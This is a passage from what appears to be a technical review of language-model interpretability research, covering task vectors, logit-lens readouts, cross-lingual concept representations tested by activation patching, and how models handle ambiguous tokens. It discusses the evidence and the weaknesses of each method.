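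A more basic problem is that Nadaf's main comparison applied the lens to hidden states without the vector added. The result therefore shows that steering can produce answers that weren't readable beforehand, as a useful intervention should, but not that the steered computation is unreadable. When Nadaf applied the lens after steering, readability rose from 1% to 92% for colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral but stayed below 8% for capitals in the base Llama.

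The Llama result looks like better support for Nadaf's conclusion, but it may partly reflect the scoring. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's next-token prediction, so an answer the model is about to output must be readable there. But Nadaf's steering score counted most answers as correct if they appeared anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test checked only the prediction for the very next token. A model that output "the city of Paris" could pass the steering test and fail the lens test. The steering score is even more lenient for first letters, which make up three of the ten cases. A model that repeated "apple" would seem to pass, because "apple" contains an "a".

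Nadaf also reported steering at the best layer and the best of at least eight strengths. This could push weak cases over the 10% threshold, though it can't explain the large effects. More importantly, every template already named the task, as in "The capital of France is", so the vector might add only a tendency to answer at once, in the format of the examples. Such a vector would also transfer well between templates, as Nadaf's generally did. The prompt about synonyms is better evidence for an instruction, because there the vector and the wording would lead to different answers.

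The unreadable top tokens don't rule out an answer list either, because the logit lens is unreliable in the early layers where many of these vectors work best. The one exception was the first-letter task, where about 82% of the base Llama vector's top tokens were single characters, but not the correct ones. Nadaf takes this as a sign that the vector encodes the operation of extracting a character, but a vector that made every letter more likely would look the same.

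### One blended example

A third possibility is that the vector stands in for an example. In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025), Dong, Jiang and colleagues propose that a task vector acts as a single demonstration, made by blending the inputs and outputs of the original ones. If the examples are pairs of vectors x_i and y_i with weights β_i, then the blended pair is

x̄ = Σ β_i x_i and ȳ = Σ β_i y_i

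In a simplified transformer with linear attention, the answer to a new input x is proportional to

ȳ (x̄ · x)

The part in brackets is a single number, so every answer points along ȳ or in the opposite direction. Such a model can't learn a task that sends x to y and y back to x, unless y = x or y = −x.

Dong and colleagues looked for the same failure in Llama-7B. With task vectors, the model turned lower-case letters into capitals with 91% accuracy and capitals into lower-case letters with 99%. When the task was to switch the case of any letter, accuracy fell to 55%, although the model scored 100% with the examples in its prompt. It typically gave the right letter, but not reliably in the right case. This shouldn't have happened if the vector had contained the instruction "switch the case", but a blend of upper-case and lower-case outputs would explain it.

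Antonyms are an exception, with 73% accuracy from the task vector and 83% from the examples. Dong and colleagues suggest that opposites behave like x and −x. That seems doubtful for words like "hot" and "cold", which share a subject and a part of speech. The model may instead have a general way of finding opposites that the vector activates.

The simplified model also predicts more failures than real task vectors show. Taken literally, it would give almost every country the same capital, because the input can change only the size and sign of the output. In Llama-13B, real task vectors were more accurate than a single real example on grammatical tasks (85% against 56%). A blend of many examples could be more useful than one, but the later layers must still do a lot that the linear model leaves out.

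### Heads that name the task

More direct evidence of an instruction comes from attention heads whose output describes the task in words. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens to the output of each head in an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters. One head favoured "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after a list of countries and capitals that didn't contain the word "city". Other heads favoured "opposite" and "reverse" when the prompt contained pairs like "narrow: wide".

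"Cities" is ambiguous evidence because it describes the kind of answer as well as the task. "Opposite" is more informative because it is neither in the examples nor a likely answer to them. But the criterion for these heads was loose, since a head qualified if one of its top ten tokens matched a list of task words in at least 10% of prompts.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the heads influence the answer. They averaged the heads' outputs on prompts about capitals, scaled up the result and inserted it into prompts containing little more than "Japan:". Across 17 tasks, this recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, while outputs from a related task, such as naming the currency, did not have the same effect. Strengthening the task-naming heads also made more of the later "retrieval heads" favour the correct answer, such as "Tokyo". This is good evidence that some heads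 specify the task and others use it to find the answer.

The same change to a model can act as an instruction or make the model say a word, depending on the strength of the change. In an experiment with programming languages, moderately strengthening the heads that favour "Python" made the model switch from JavaScript to Python code 90% of the time. Strengthening them further made it repeat the word "Python".

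On average, 73% of a task's naming heads were the same whether the prompt described the task or gave examples. Yang and colleagues regard these heads as distinct from those behind function vectors, which depend much more on the style of the prompt. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both written instructions and examples. In the Llama-3.1-8B models, only 4 of the top 20 heads were the same for instructions and examples. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, although in some models doubling a single vector helped about as much.

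A function vector is therefore probably only part of how a model represents a task. Li and colleagues found a similar split in Gemma 3 models. A linear probe could identify the task from tokens throughout the prompt, but restoring the task in a new prompt mostly required the state at the colon before an answer. Even that state transferred little of the model's ability on two counting tasks.

### The same answers with different pairings

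So far, an instruction explains the results for opposites better, but a list of likely answers could still explain much of the effect for capitals. Researchers could test this by measuring how much the vector raises "Paris" and "Berlin" after "France". A list should raise both about equally, while an instruction should raise "Paris" more. It would also help to extract the vector only from European examples and test it on Japan, but a vector that raised capitals in general would pass that test too.

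A stricter test would use two tasks with the same answers, much as Stolfo and colleagues compared sums with the same result. One set of prompts could pair every month with the next month, and another could pair every month with the previous one. Both sets would contain the same twelve inputs and outputs, so a list of the demonstrated answers would be identical for the two tasks, as would an evenly weighted blend of the examples. If, given "June", the model answered "July" with the first task's vector and "May" with the second's, the vectors would have to contain information about how the inputs and outputs are paired. Shan's experiment with next and previous items came close to this test, but it used written instructions.

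*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer transformers to infer from examples which number k to add. The task vectors for different values of k lay almost on a straight line, and moving along the line changed the number added by roughly the corresponding amount. A vector halfway between "add 2" and "add 4" should therefore make the model turn 5 into 8. A mixture of two lists of likely answers would make a whole range of numbers more likely without singling out 8, so these vectors seem to specify the operation. But the models learned only this task, and a large language model may represent addition differently.

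## What happens when one computation can be voiced in several languages?

Researchers can keep the words fixed and change the operation by comparing two tasks with the same set of answers. They can also use translation to change the token while keeping practically the same concept, as with "flower", "fleur" and "花". If part of a hidden state is the same whichever of these words the model is about to say, that part can't just be preparation for the word. Anthropic has asked whether there is a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" or a core that all the languages share.

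### English words on the way to a Chinese answer

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, studied this question in Llama 2, a family of open Meta models whose training text was about 90% English and only 0.13% Chinese. They showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur" and an opening quotation mark, so that the next token should be 花. They used only Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, which let them use the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer. They avoided the tuned lens because it learns to match the final output, which would have hidden any English step.

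In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it later and climbed steeply in the last five layers. The pattern was the same in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

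One interpretation is that Llama 2 translates the French word into English and then into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the middle layers represent the concept of a flower, and that English words happen to be the closest labels for it. The vocabulary has no language-neutral token for a flower, so the logit lens has to return a word from some language.

A small example shows how this could work. Let c be the concept of a flower, e whatever is peculiar to the English word and z whatever is peculiar to the Chinese one. All three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose the unembedding rows are

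"flower" = 0.8·c + 0.6·e

"花" = 0.6·c + 0.8·z

The hidden state 10·c has no English component, but the logit lens gives "flower" a logit of 8 and 花 a logit of 6, which makes "flower" about seven times as probable. If later layers add 5·z, the logit of 花 rises to 10, above that of "flower". The logit lens's top word therefore changes from English to Chinese, although the model never represented an English word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that English words align more closely with the concept because the model saw so much English in training.

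They also measured how closely the hidden states line up with the unembedding rows overall, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. In the largest model, the score stayed around 20% until layer 70 of 80, then rose to 30% as Chinese became dominant. So most of the middle-layer state didn't line up with words in any language. This fits the second reading, but it doesn't rule out the first, because a model that had translated "fleur" into "flower" would still have to represent the context and the target language in the same vector.

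Even when the model only had to repeat a French, German or Russian word, English usually appeared first. Repeating a word requires no translation, so English seems more like a label than a step in the computation. However, a model that routinely converted everything into English would behave the same way. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) applied the logit lens to longer text in several languages and presented evidence that models do favour English representations.

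Newer models don't always show English in their middle layers. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens on the first token that three models produce when they begin to reason. In CAT-Thinking, which reasons in Japanese, the readouts were mostly Japanese from the early layers on. Qwen-3 and Swallow showed many Chinese tokens. The study describes the lens as suggestive evidence, not causal, and the first word of a chain of reasoning is a different case from a translated noun. Still, the results suggest that the language of the readout depends on how the model was trained. They don't show whether that language is only a label, because a model could in principle use Chinese or Japanese words in its computation, just as it could use English ones.

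### Changing the language without changing the concept

Some of the same researchers then turned from reading hidden states to replacing them. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, ran Llama 2 7B on pairs of translation prompts that had nothing in common except their format. In the paper's example, a source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and a target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". Each prompt begins with five worked examples and ends in an opening quotation mark. The researchers copied the hidden state at that last mark from the source run into the target run, one layer at a time. The answer depended on the layer:

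| Layer of the patch (0 to 31) | Answer in the target run | What the patch changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | "柠檬", lemon in Chinese | nothing |
| 12–16 | "limone", lemon in Italian | the language |
| 17–31 | "libro", book in Italian | the language and the concept |

In the middle row, the model answers with the Italian for "lemon", which neither prompt asks for, so it must have combined the output language of one prompt with the concept of the other. By layer 12, the state at the quotation mark evidently specifies which language to answer in. The concept reaches that position a few layers later, from the word to be translated, which is still "citron" in the patched run. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the language may be encoded as a function vector, which the model computes from the five examples.

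This order doesn't always hold. Dumas and colleagues report that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse in questions about facts, where the concept came before the language. The effect in the middle row was smaller in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, which suggests the two steps overlap more in those models.

The table shows that the language and the concept appear at different layers. It doesn't show that one hidden state can hold the two separately, because the state copied at layers 12–16 contained a language but not yet a concept, and once the concept was present, the patch moved both together.

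Dumas and colleagues therefore patched a different position. From a chosen layer onward, they replaced the hidden states at "citron" with those at the German word for "book". When they started anywhere between layers 0 and 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book", so this time the patch had changed the concept but not the language. The patch can't have carried a finished answer, because the source prompt's answer was in Italian.

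Two explanations remained. The model might represent the concept of a book independently of any language and have one procedure for expressing concepts in Chinese. Or it might represent "book in German" as a single unit and have a separate procedure for every pair of languages, including German to Chinese.

### Averaging a concept over languages

To choose between these explanations, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over several languages. If the state for concept C in language i is a sum z_C + z_i, then the average over k languages is

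z_C + (z_1 + … + z_k) / k

For each concept, the researchers averaged the model's internal representations from five source prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. They put this average in the layers above the French word in the target prompt. Averaging keeps the concept intact and blurs the language parts together. If concept and language are inseparable, the model should be unable to translate from the average.

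Averaging states across languages raised the probability of the right Chinese word more than using the state from a single prompt. Averaging over five sets of examples in the same two languages gave no such gain, so the improvement came from mixing languages. The gain also appeared in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which was trained specifically to be multilingual. When the researchers put averaged states into a prompt that asked for definitions, the model wrote definitions about as good as those it gives for an ordinary word, or slightly better.

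This is good evidence for a shared representation, but it has two weaknesses. Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the word the model was supposed to produce. The argument also assumes that a mixture of language-specific states would be useless. Suppose the model has a separate direction for "book" in each language, and a separate route from each direction to the Chinese word. The average would then activate five routes, each at a fifth of its normal strength, and their combined effect could be about as strong as one route at full strength. Real layers are not that linear, so some loss seems likely, but not certain.

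*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) removed the first weakness by leaving English and both languages of the target prompt out of the average. For a French-to-English prompt, it averaged over 42 pairs of other languages. The study used 26 snapshots from the training of EuroLLM, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters. For most target pairs, inserting the average gave the right word at least as often as letting the model translate the word normally, and this was already true early in training.

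They also had the model copy English words and used the resulting hidden states as patches. If the model worked in English, an English state should be the best one to insert. But when the answer had to be in Chinese or Russian, the English state did no better than the average over other languages, and sometimes did worse, which Körner and colleagues call surprising. This is evidence against the idea that the model's middle layers work only in English, though the comparison favors the average, which smooths out noise from dozens of prompts, while the English state came from one. English still had an advantage as the output language, since patching helped most when the answer was in English, less when it was in Chinese and least when it was in Russian.

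Körner and colleagues then read the outputs by hand and found that some of the gain from averaging had little to do with better translation. French "avocat" means both "attorney" and "avocado". Without the patch, the model could answer "avocado", which was marked wrong because the dataset listed only "attorney", the answer the model gave with the patch. The patch also changed the model's answer for Spanish "mañana" from "morning" to "tomorrow". The other languages in the average have separate words for the two senses, so the average contains only the sense used in the dataset. Averaging also stopped the model from copying words that look the same in both languages.

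This points to a general problem with averaging. Suppose the state for a concept in language i is really

z_C + z_i + d_i

where d_i is whatever belongs to that concept only in that language, such as the avocado sense of "avocat". Averaging shrinks d_i along with z_i. The experiment can therefore succeed even if the model relies heavily on d_i whenever it processes ordinary French. A successful average shows that a usable common part exists, but not how much of the model's normal processing depends on it.

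The choice of words also hides differences between languages. Dumas and colleagues took their words from a list of 200 drawable things, and they acknowledge that they did not study concepts tied to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. Körner and colleagues used a wider vocabulary, but only nouns, partly because Schut and colleagues had found that function words are often specific to a language. Even among nouns, patching worsened the results for the rarest ones when the input was French or Spanish.

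### Operation, operand and language in one prompt

Neither translation study tried to replace one operation with another. Lindsey and colleagues did. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced which features led to the answer. They then replaced groups of features with groups from other prompts, one part of the task at a time:

| What they exchanged | Where | Answer |
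|---|---|---|
| "antonym" for "synonym" | last position, middle layers | a synonym of "small", in the language of the prompt |
| "small" for "hot" | the word "small", early layers | the opposite of "hot", in the language of the prompt |
| one language for another | last position, first few layers | the opposite of "small", in the new language |

The new features for the operation and the operand came from English prompts, but they also worked in French and Chinese. This is hard to explain as a transferred answer, because an English answer carried over by the patch would have come out in English, whereas the model produced the appropriate word in each language. The features also bear on the question that averaging left open. Of the 27 features in the groups labelled as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, which would not happen if the model had a separate direction for each language.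 However, only ten of the 27 had enough influence to appear in the simplified causal maps of all three prompts, so the model may not use the shared features in the same way each time.

The exchange of operations should be interpreted with some caution. Lindsey and colleagues had to turn the synonym features up to six times their natural level, though they are somewhat reassured that the answer flipped at about the same point, around four times, in all three languages. There may also be a simpler explanation. If the intervention only stopped the model from taking the opposite, the idea of smallness would remain, and the model could naturally answer with a word for "small". A stricter test would swap in a third operation whose answer "small" alone doesn't suggest. The maps also miss part of the mechanism, because the antonym features seem to act partly by changing where the model attends, which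 the method can't trace.

In Haiku too, the shared features for largeness promoted English "large" and "big" more directly than their French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on additional features for saying a particular word in a particular language. Similarly, in the flower example, the shared concept favours the English word, and the Chinese word needs an additional push. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as its default output.

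To see how far this extends beyond antonyms, they compared the features active on paragraphs with those active on their translations. In the first and last layers, most features were specific to one language. In the middle layers, translations shared many more features than unrelated paragraphs did. The overlap was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) identified concepts in a different way and similarly found that the overlap between English and Mandarin sentences was close to zero in GPT-2, which learned almost entirely from English, and higher in multilingual Llama and Qwen models.

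A newer experiment with the Chinese antonym prompt intervened on the result instead of the operation or the operand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues read the middle layers with the Jacobian lens, which scores tokens by a hidden state's average effect on what the model outputs now or later. The lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer 大. When the researchers swapped the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长, the Chinese word for "long".

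"Long" is not an opposite of "small", so the later layers can't have been computing the opposite again. They seem to have translated the result they were given into Chinese. The readout also contained the word "Chinese", and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately tracks the language it has to answer in.

The experiment shows that a direction with an English label can affect a Chinese answer, but not that the direction represents an English word, because the lens is biased toward English labels. If most of the passages that the lens averages over are in English, as seems likely, then strengthening a language-neutral idea of largeness will usually raise the probability of "big" and rarely that of 大. The lens would then label the idea "big" even if the model was not biased toward English. The directions for "long" and 长 may also overlap,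 in which case part of the increase in 长's probability came directly from the swap. We would expect the answer 长 whether the model pivots through English or uses a concept shared across languages.

### Naming a language and writing in it

When the output language changes and the concept doesn't, something in the model must represent the language. The word "Chinese" in the readout is an obvious candidate. Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of representation with eight short passages, each in a language that the text never names. They posed four kinds of task about each passage and then exchanged the lens direction for its language with that of another language. For a Spanish passage, they exchanged "Spanish" for "French":

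| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Use the language to answer a question, such as naming a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language, after the insertion of a French sentence | yes | yes |

The swap also changed the answers to other questions in the second task. The word for "hello" went from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the currency before the euro from the peseta to the franc. Across the eight passages, the answers to the first two tasks followed the swap almost every time, while the answers to the other two hardly changed.

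The swap shows that the model uses its representation of "Spanish" to talk about the language and to reason from it, but chooses Spanish words by some other means. The name of the language was about equally readable in all four tasks, so a researcher who had only the readout could reasonably have concluded, wrongly, that the model writes Spanish because it represents "Spanish" at those positions. The character count for line breaks showed a similar split between reporting and writing.

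The researchers made the swap only across the question's tokens. To continue the text, the model could still use the passage, where every word is recognisably Spanish. It could have used the passage to name the language too, but evidently didn't, so the two tasks do depend on different things. However, the experiment doesn't show where the information that keeps the continuation in Spanish is stored.

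The features that Lindsey and colleagues exchanged did change the language of the answer. They included features for things like an opening quotation mark in a French text, which are closer to "the text so far is French" than to the word "French". The comparison is loose because the experiments used different Claude models and different kinds of text, but it suggests that a model can have at least two representations of a language, one as a topic and one as a setting for its own writing. Researchers who want to change the wording without changing the reasoning need to find the second representation.

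### How much do languages share?

Grammar is an interesting case because it seems to belong entirely to the wording. Whether one writes "speak" or "speaks" makes no difference to the idea, and each language has its own endings. We might therefore expect each language to have its own machinery for them. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, tested this for present-tense verbs in 29 languages and six open models. Their prompts named a verb and gave a pronoun, and the model had to produce the matching form. They then changed the pronoun and restored the output of one attention head at a time from the original run. If Δ is the logit of the right ending minus the logit of the ending for the other pronoun, a head's score is

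(Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed)

A score of 1 means that this head alone brings back the model's full preference for the right ending.

This gives a map of the heads that matter for each language. The maps were clearly similar across 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, even between languages that aren't closely related. To compare these with languages such as Chinese and Swedish, whose verbs don't change in this way, the researchers used a broader score based only on the correct form's logit. On that score, the two groups' maps were much less similar to each other. English falls in between because its verbs change only in forms like "she speaks", and its map was closer to those of the first group in exactly those cases. Gidi and colleagues conclude that languages share circuitry when they require the same grammatical operation.

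So several languages seem to share even some of the computation that chooses a word form. The maps show that the same heads matter in Spanish and Polish, for example, and that these heads distribute their attention in similar ways. But they don't show that a head's output from one language would work in the other, because each patch was made within a single language. The prompts were also translations of one fixed template, which may have made the maps more similar.

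For more complex properties, the shared part can be smaller than it looks. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) studied how Qwen3-32B's normal behaviour as a helpful assistant differs from its behaviour when it plays a character. In each of 31 languages, they subtracted the average hidden state during role-play from the average during normal answers. They then compared each resulting direction with the English one using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

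The cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.91 for Spanish to 0.38 for Swahili. Squaring these values shows that the English direction accounts for about 83% of the Spanish direction's squared length but only 14% of the Swahili direction's. Noise isn't the main reason for the low Swahili cosine, because two separate measurements in Swahili agreed at 0.89. Cosines tended to be higher for languages with more text on the web, averaging 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.58 for low-resource ones.

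Part of the difference might come from the method. The model played its characters convincingly in 82% of responses in high-resource languages but in only 38% in low-resource ones. Yoo and colleagues found the same trend when they included every response, which makes this gap less worrying. However, no human checked the machine-translated prompts, so translation errors could still explain some of the difference.

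Reading the directions out as words would have missed most of this variation. When Yoo and colleagues broke each direction down with the Jacobian lens, the first token was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages, so directions that differ considerably can evidently receive the same English label.

Averaging the directions would also hide some of the differences between languages. Chinese was an outlier despite its abundant text, with a mean cosine of only 0.51 to the other 29 non-English languages, while those 29 had a mean cosine of 0.785 with each other. If we scale the 29 directions to the same length and average them, the result has a cosine of only about 0.57 with the Chinese direction. Its mean cosine with the 29 is about 0.89, which would look like strong support for one universal direction if Chinese were not checked separately.

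## What happens when one token can stand for several meanings?

Translation expresses the same concept in a different word, but one token can also express different concepts. A word can have several senses, as "bank" does. Words in two languages can share a spelling, such as English "gift" (a present) and German "Gift" (poison). German capitalises its nouns, so these tokens coincide mainly where the English word is capitalised too, as at the start of a sentence. Different words can also begin with the same token.

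In each case, the ambiguous token may be one that the model reads or one that it is about to say:

| Source of the ambiguity | The model reads it | The model is about to say it |
|---|---|---|
| Several senses | "bank" after "steep" or "closed" | "May" as a month or as the start of a wish |
| Two languages | "Gift" in an English or a German text | "Gift" as the word for a present or for poison |
| A shared first piece | "fo" at the start of "folder" or "food" | "black" before "hole" or "coffee" |

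A token starts out as the same vector every time the model reads it. Grindrod (2024), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, compares this vector to a standing word meaning, which attention then adapts to the context. Researchers can look for this adaptation in the token's hidden states at later layers. Each token the model could output also has a single row in the unembedding, whatever it means. The month "May" and the verb "May" therefore share one score, and the model doesn't have to choose a sense before producing the token. It can work out the sense afterwards, when it reads "May" back.

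*Putting words in context* (2019) studied an LSTM, an older type of language model, and compared its hidden state after reading a word with its state just before, when it was still predicting that word. In higher layers, information about the word became harder to recover from the state after reading and easier to recover from the state before. Most later evidence concerns words that the model has read.

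### Words with several senses

Tuomi's method of subtracting one prompt's hidden state from another's can separate the senses of "bank". Tuomi compared "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2, taking both hidden states at "bank". The "steep" side of the difference gave "slopes" and "erosion", and the "closed" side gave "doors", "branch" and "Frankfurt". "Slopes" and "doors" are weak evidence, because "steep" and "closed" could suggest them on their own. "Branch" and "Frankfurt" are better evidence for the financial sense. Subtracting "the steep hill" from "the closed shop" would show how many of these words come from the adjectives alone.

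In *The Elephant in the Question*, Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) tested more words, using models that generate both text and images. They put the hidden state above an ambiguous word in place of "thing" in a request for "a photo of a thing", then checked what the model drew. Each of 20 words appeared twice in a sentence, such as one about a whiskered seal and a red wax seal. A sentence counted as a success only if both pictures were right. They also tested each sentence with the two meanings in reverse order.

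One model succeeded on 12.5 of the 20 words (the half comes from averaging the two orders) and three others on 15. When the researchers randomly swapped the labels for the two meanings, the scores fell by half, as we would expect if the models almost never drew them the wrong way round. The second "seal" in a sentence comes after the clues for both meanings, so the model must also have connected each clue with the right occurrence.

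The hidden state at an ambiguous word can contain the right sense only if the clue comes before the word. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) includes the sentences "We had to cancel our dinner reservation" and "They tried to cancel the celebrity online". Little before "cancel" distinguishes the two senses, so similar hidden states at that word wouldn't mean that the model had failed to distinguish them. In other pairs, such as "wood chip" and "silicon chip", the clue comes first.

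When the clue to a word's meaning comes before the word, the model could carry the clue forward or combine it with the word. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) estimates the share of each by comparing hidden states for two uses of the same token. A general carry-over from the preceding text predicted only 8–21% of the word-specific difference between the uses, and the other 79–92% required processing that depended on the word itself.

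### Hot dogs and cold dogs

Tuomi traced this processing further with "hot dog". Phi-2 continues "The hot dog was" with "too spicy for the child" and "The cold dog was" with "shivering in the snow". Tuomi replaced single hidden states in the first prompt with those from the second. At layer 2, replacing the state above "dog" changed the continuation to "panting heavily", but replacing the state above "hot" still gave "too hot to eat". By layer 20, replacing the state above "dog" no longer had an effect, while replacing the one above "was" produced a continuation about a shivering dog. The model evidently combines "hot" and "dog" at "dog" in the early layers, then passes the result to "was", where it affects the next word.

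To find out what the distinction consists of, Tuomi built an edible axis, which is the average hidden state for nouns like "steak" minus the average for objects like "rock". A pet axis did the same with nouns like "puppy". Tuomi then moved the cold-dog state at "was" towards the hot-dog state along one or both axes, which made it more edible or less like a pet, and measured

food fraction = P(food words) / (P(food words) + P(animal words))

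At layer 20, the edible axis alone gave a fraction of 0.03 and the pet axis alone gave 0.01, but the two together gave 0.98. A temperature axis had almost no effect, which makes sense because a hot dog can be served cold. Tuomi concludes that the model predicts food only when edibility is high and petness is low.

The jump to 0.98 looks like a switch with two conditions, but simple addition could produce it too. Suppose each axis adds a fixed amount to the log odds, the logarithm of P(food words)/P(animal words). Fractions of 0.03, 0.01 and 0.98 correspond to log odds of about −3.5, −4.6 and 3.9. If the cold-dog prompt starts at −12, the edible axis must add 8.5 and the pet axis 7.4, and

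−12 + 8.5 + 7.4 = 3.9

A start at −12 means a food fraction of about six in a million, which would round to the 0.00 that Tuomi reports. So we can't tell from these numbers whether the model does more than add the two properties together. The numbers also come from one pair of prompts in one model, and the axes overlap. At layer 24, the edible axis alone gave 0.53.

To test whether other models also distinguish "hot dog" from "cold dog", Tuomi trained a probe on the hidden states of clear food nouns and animal nouns, then applied it to "dog" in both phrases. In Phi-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe gave "hot dog" at least a 99% probability of being food and "cold dog" at most 1%. Subtracting the hidden states at "dog" in the two prompts put a food word in the top ten only in Phi-2. Averaging over five contrasts, such as "angry dog" and "pet dog", put a food word in the top ten in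 Pythia but not in Qwen. All three models therefore contain information that separates the phrases, whether or not it can be read as a food word. But the probe may partly respond to "hot" as a word about cooking, which a test on "hot cat" could reveal.

### Spellings shared by two languages

False friends, words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning, are common. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) uses a list of 511 Dutch-English false friends, along with 2,806 words that share both form and meaning. "Met" is a verb in English but means "with" in Dutch. "Monster" belongs to both groups because in Dutch it can mean either a monster or a sample.

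False friends could confuse a model, since their unrelated meanings start from the same vector. To test this, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025), in *False Friends Are Not Foes*, trained bilingual models whose languages shared different sets of tokens. Any overlap, even between tokens with different meanings, helped the models represent relations in meaning across the languages. Models whose languages had no tokens in common did much worse at this. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) tests false friends between English and Spanish, French or German, with less encouraging results, as its title suggests. Both results can be true, because shared tokens may help two languages align overall even if words like "Gift" cause mistakes.

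Neither result shows how a model chooses between "present" and "poison" when it reads "Gift". A researcher could adapt the "bank" experiment by putting "Gift" after an English text and a German text with similar content, then comparing the hidden states. The difference would also include the effect of the text's language, so the researcher would have to subtract the difference measured the same way for a word that means the same in both languages, such as "Hand".

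### The meaning of a word the model hasn't said yet

Researchers have done few direct tests of what happens when a model is about to output an ambiguous token. None of the experiments with ambiguous words described so far keeps the next token fixed while changing its meaning. One test could use two prompts that both lead to "May", one asking for the month after April and the other for the first word of "May the Force be with you". Researchers could copy the hidden state from just before the answer into a neutral prompt and see whether the model follows "May" with a date or a wish. This would be more informative than comparing the two prompts' hidden states, which could differ simply because the prompts are about different things.

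A token can still stand for several meanings when a readout is restricted to a single question. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They used a single matrix to approximate a model's answer to a fixed question, such as what colour an object is. The matrix maps the object's representation directly to token scores.

This readout sometimes gave "taxi" when the question was about colour and the answer was "yellow". The researchers filtered out such mistakes by allowing only tokens to which the model generally assigns a high probability as answers to the question. But such a filter can't separate the two meanings of a word like "orange", because the colour and the fruit share one token and therefore one score.

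The last layer is probably a poor place to look for a difference between two senses of a token. De Senneville and colleagues cite earlier findings that inputs with the same next token have almost identical hidden states there. Later positions can't access that final state through attention, so keeping the sense of "May" in it would serve no purpose. They can access the states in lower layers, where the sense might still be useful.

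Hidden states can contain information about words beyond the next one. *Future Lens* (2023) showed this in GPT-J by decoding several upcoming tokens from a single state. In one example, a state from layer 25 at the word "from" strongly predicted "Back to the Future". The decoding was more accurate when the model gave its predicted next token a higher probability.

To choose between "a" and "an", a language model needs to look ahead, because the right article depends on the sound of the next word. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) trained a map from the hidden state before the article to the final state at the article. In late layers, the mapped state predicted the word that would follow the article. So two states that both lead to "a" can contain predictions of different next words. The study kept only examples where the model's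 top predictions for both the article and the next word were correct, so it doesn't show how often this happens in general.

### Words that share a first piece

When a model reads "fo", the next piece could be "lder" or "od". The hidden state above "fo" is the same for "folder" and "food" if the preceding text is the same, so the model has to assemble the word at a later piece. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) studied this in Llama 2 7B by splitting words that the model normally reads as single tokens and comparing the late hidden state at the last piece with the state for the whole word. The cosine was 0.94 for "folder" but only 0.51 for "food".

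To find the cause, researchers copied parts of the calculation from words that the model assembled well into words that it assembled badly. When the two words had the same last piece, like "poor" and "error", copying the attention output of an early layer closed 53% of the gap. When they had the same first piece, like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. Attention evidently brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current one. When the first piece is the same, attention brings in nearly the same information for both words, so the MLP has to distinguish them.

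If the model is about to say the word, it may already represent the whole of it at the first piece, but a list of tokens can't show which word it is. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photo" in a Jacobian lens readout, which might belong to "photoperiodism" (the response of plants and animals to day length) or to some other word. This follows from what a token's probability means. If P(photosynthesis) stands for the probability that the model goes on to write that whole word, then

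P(photo) = P(photoperiodism) + P(photosynthesis) + …

where the sum includes every word that the tokenizer starts with this piece. A probability of 0.5 could be 0.4 + 0.1 or 0.1 + 0.4. A middle-layer lens has the same problem, because it has only one direction for "photo" and every one of these words can contribute to it.

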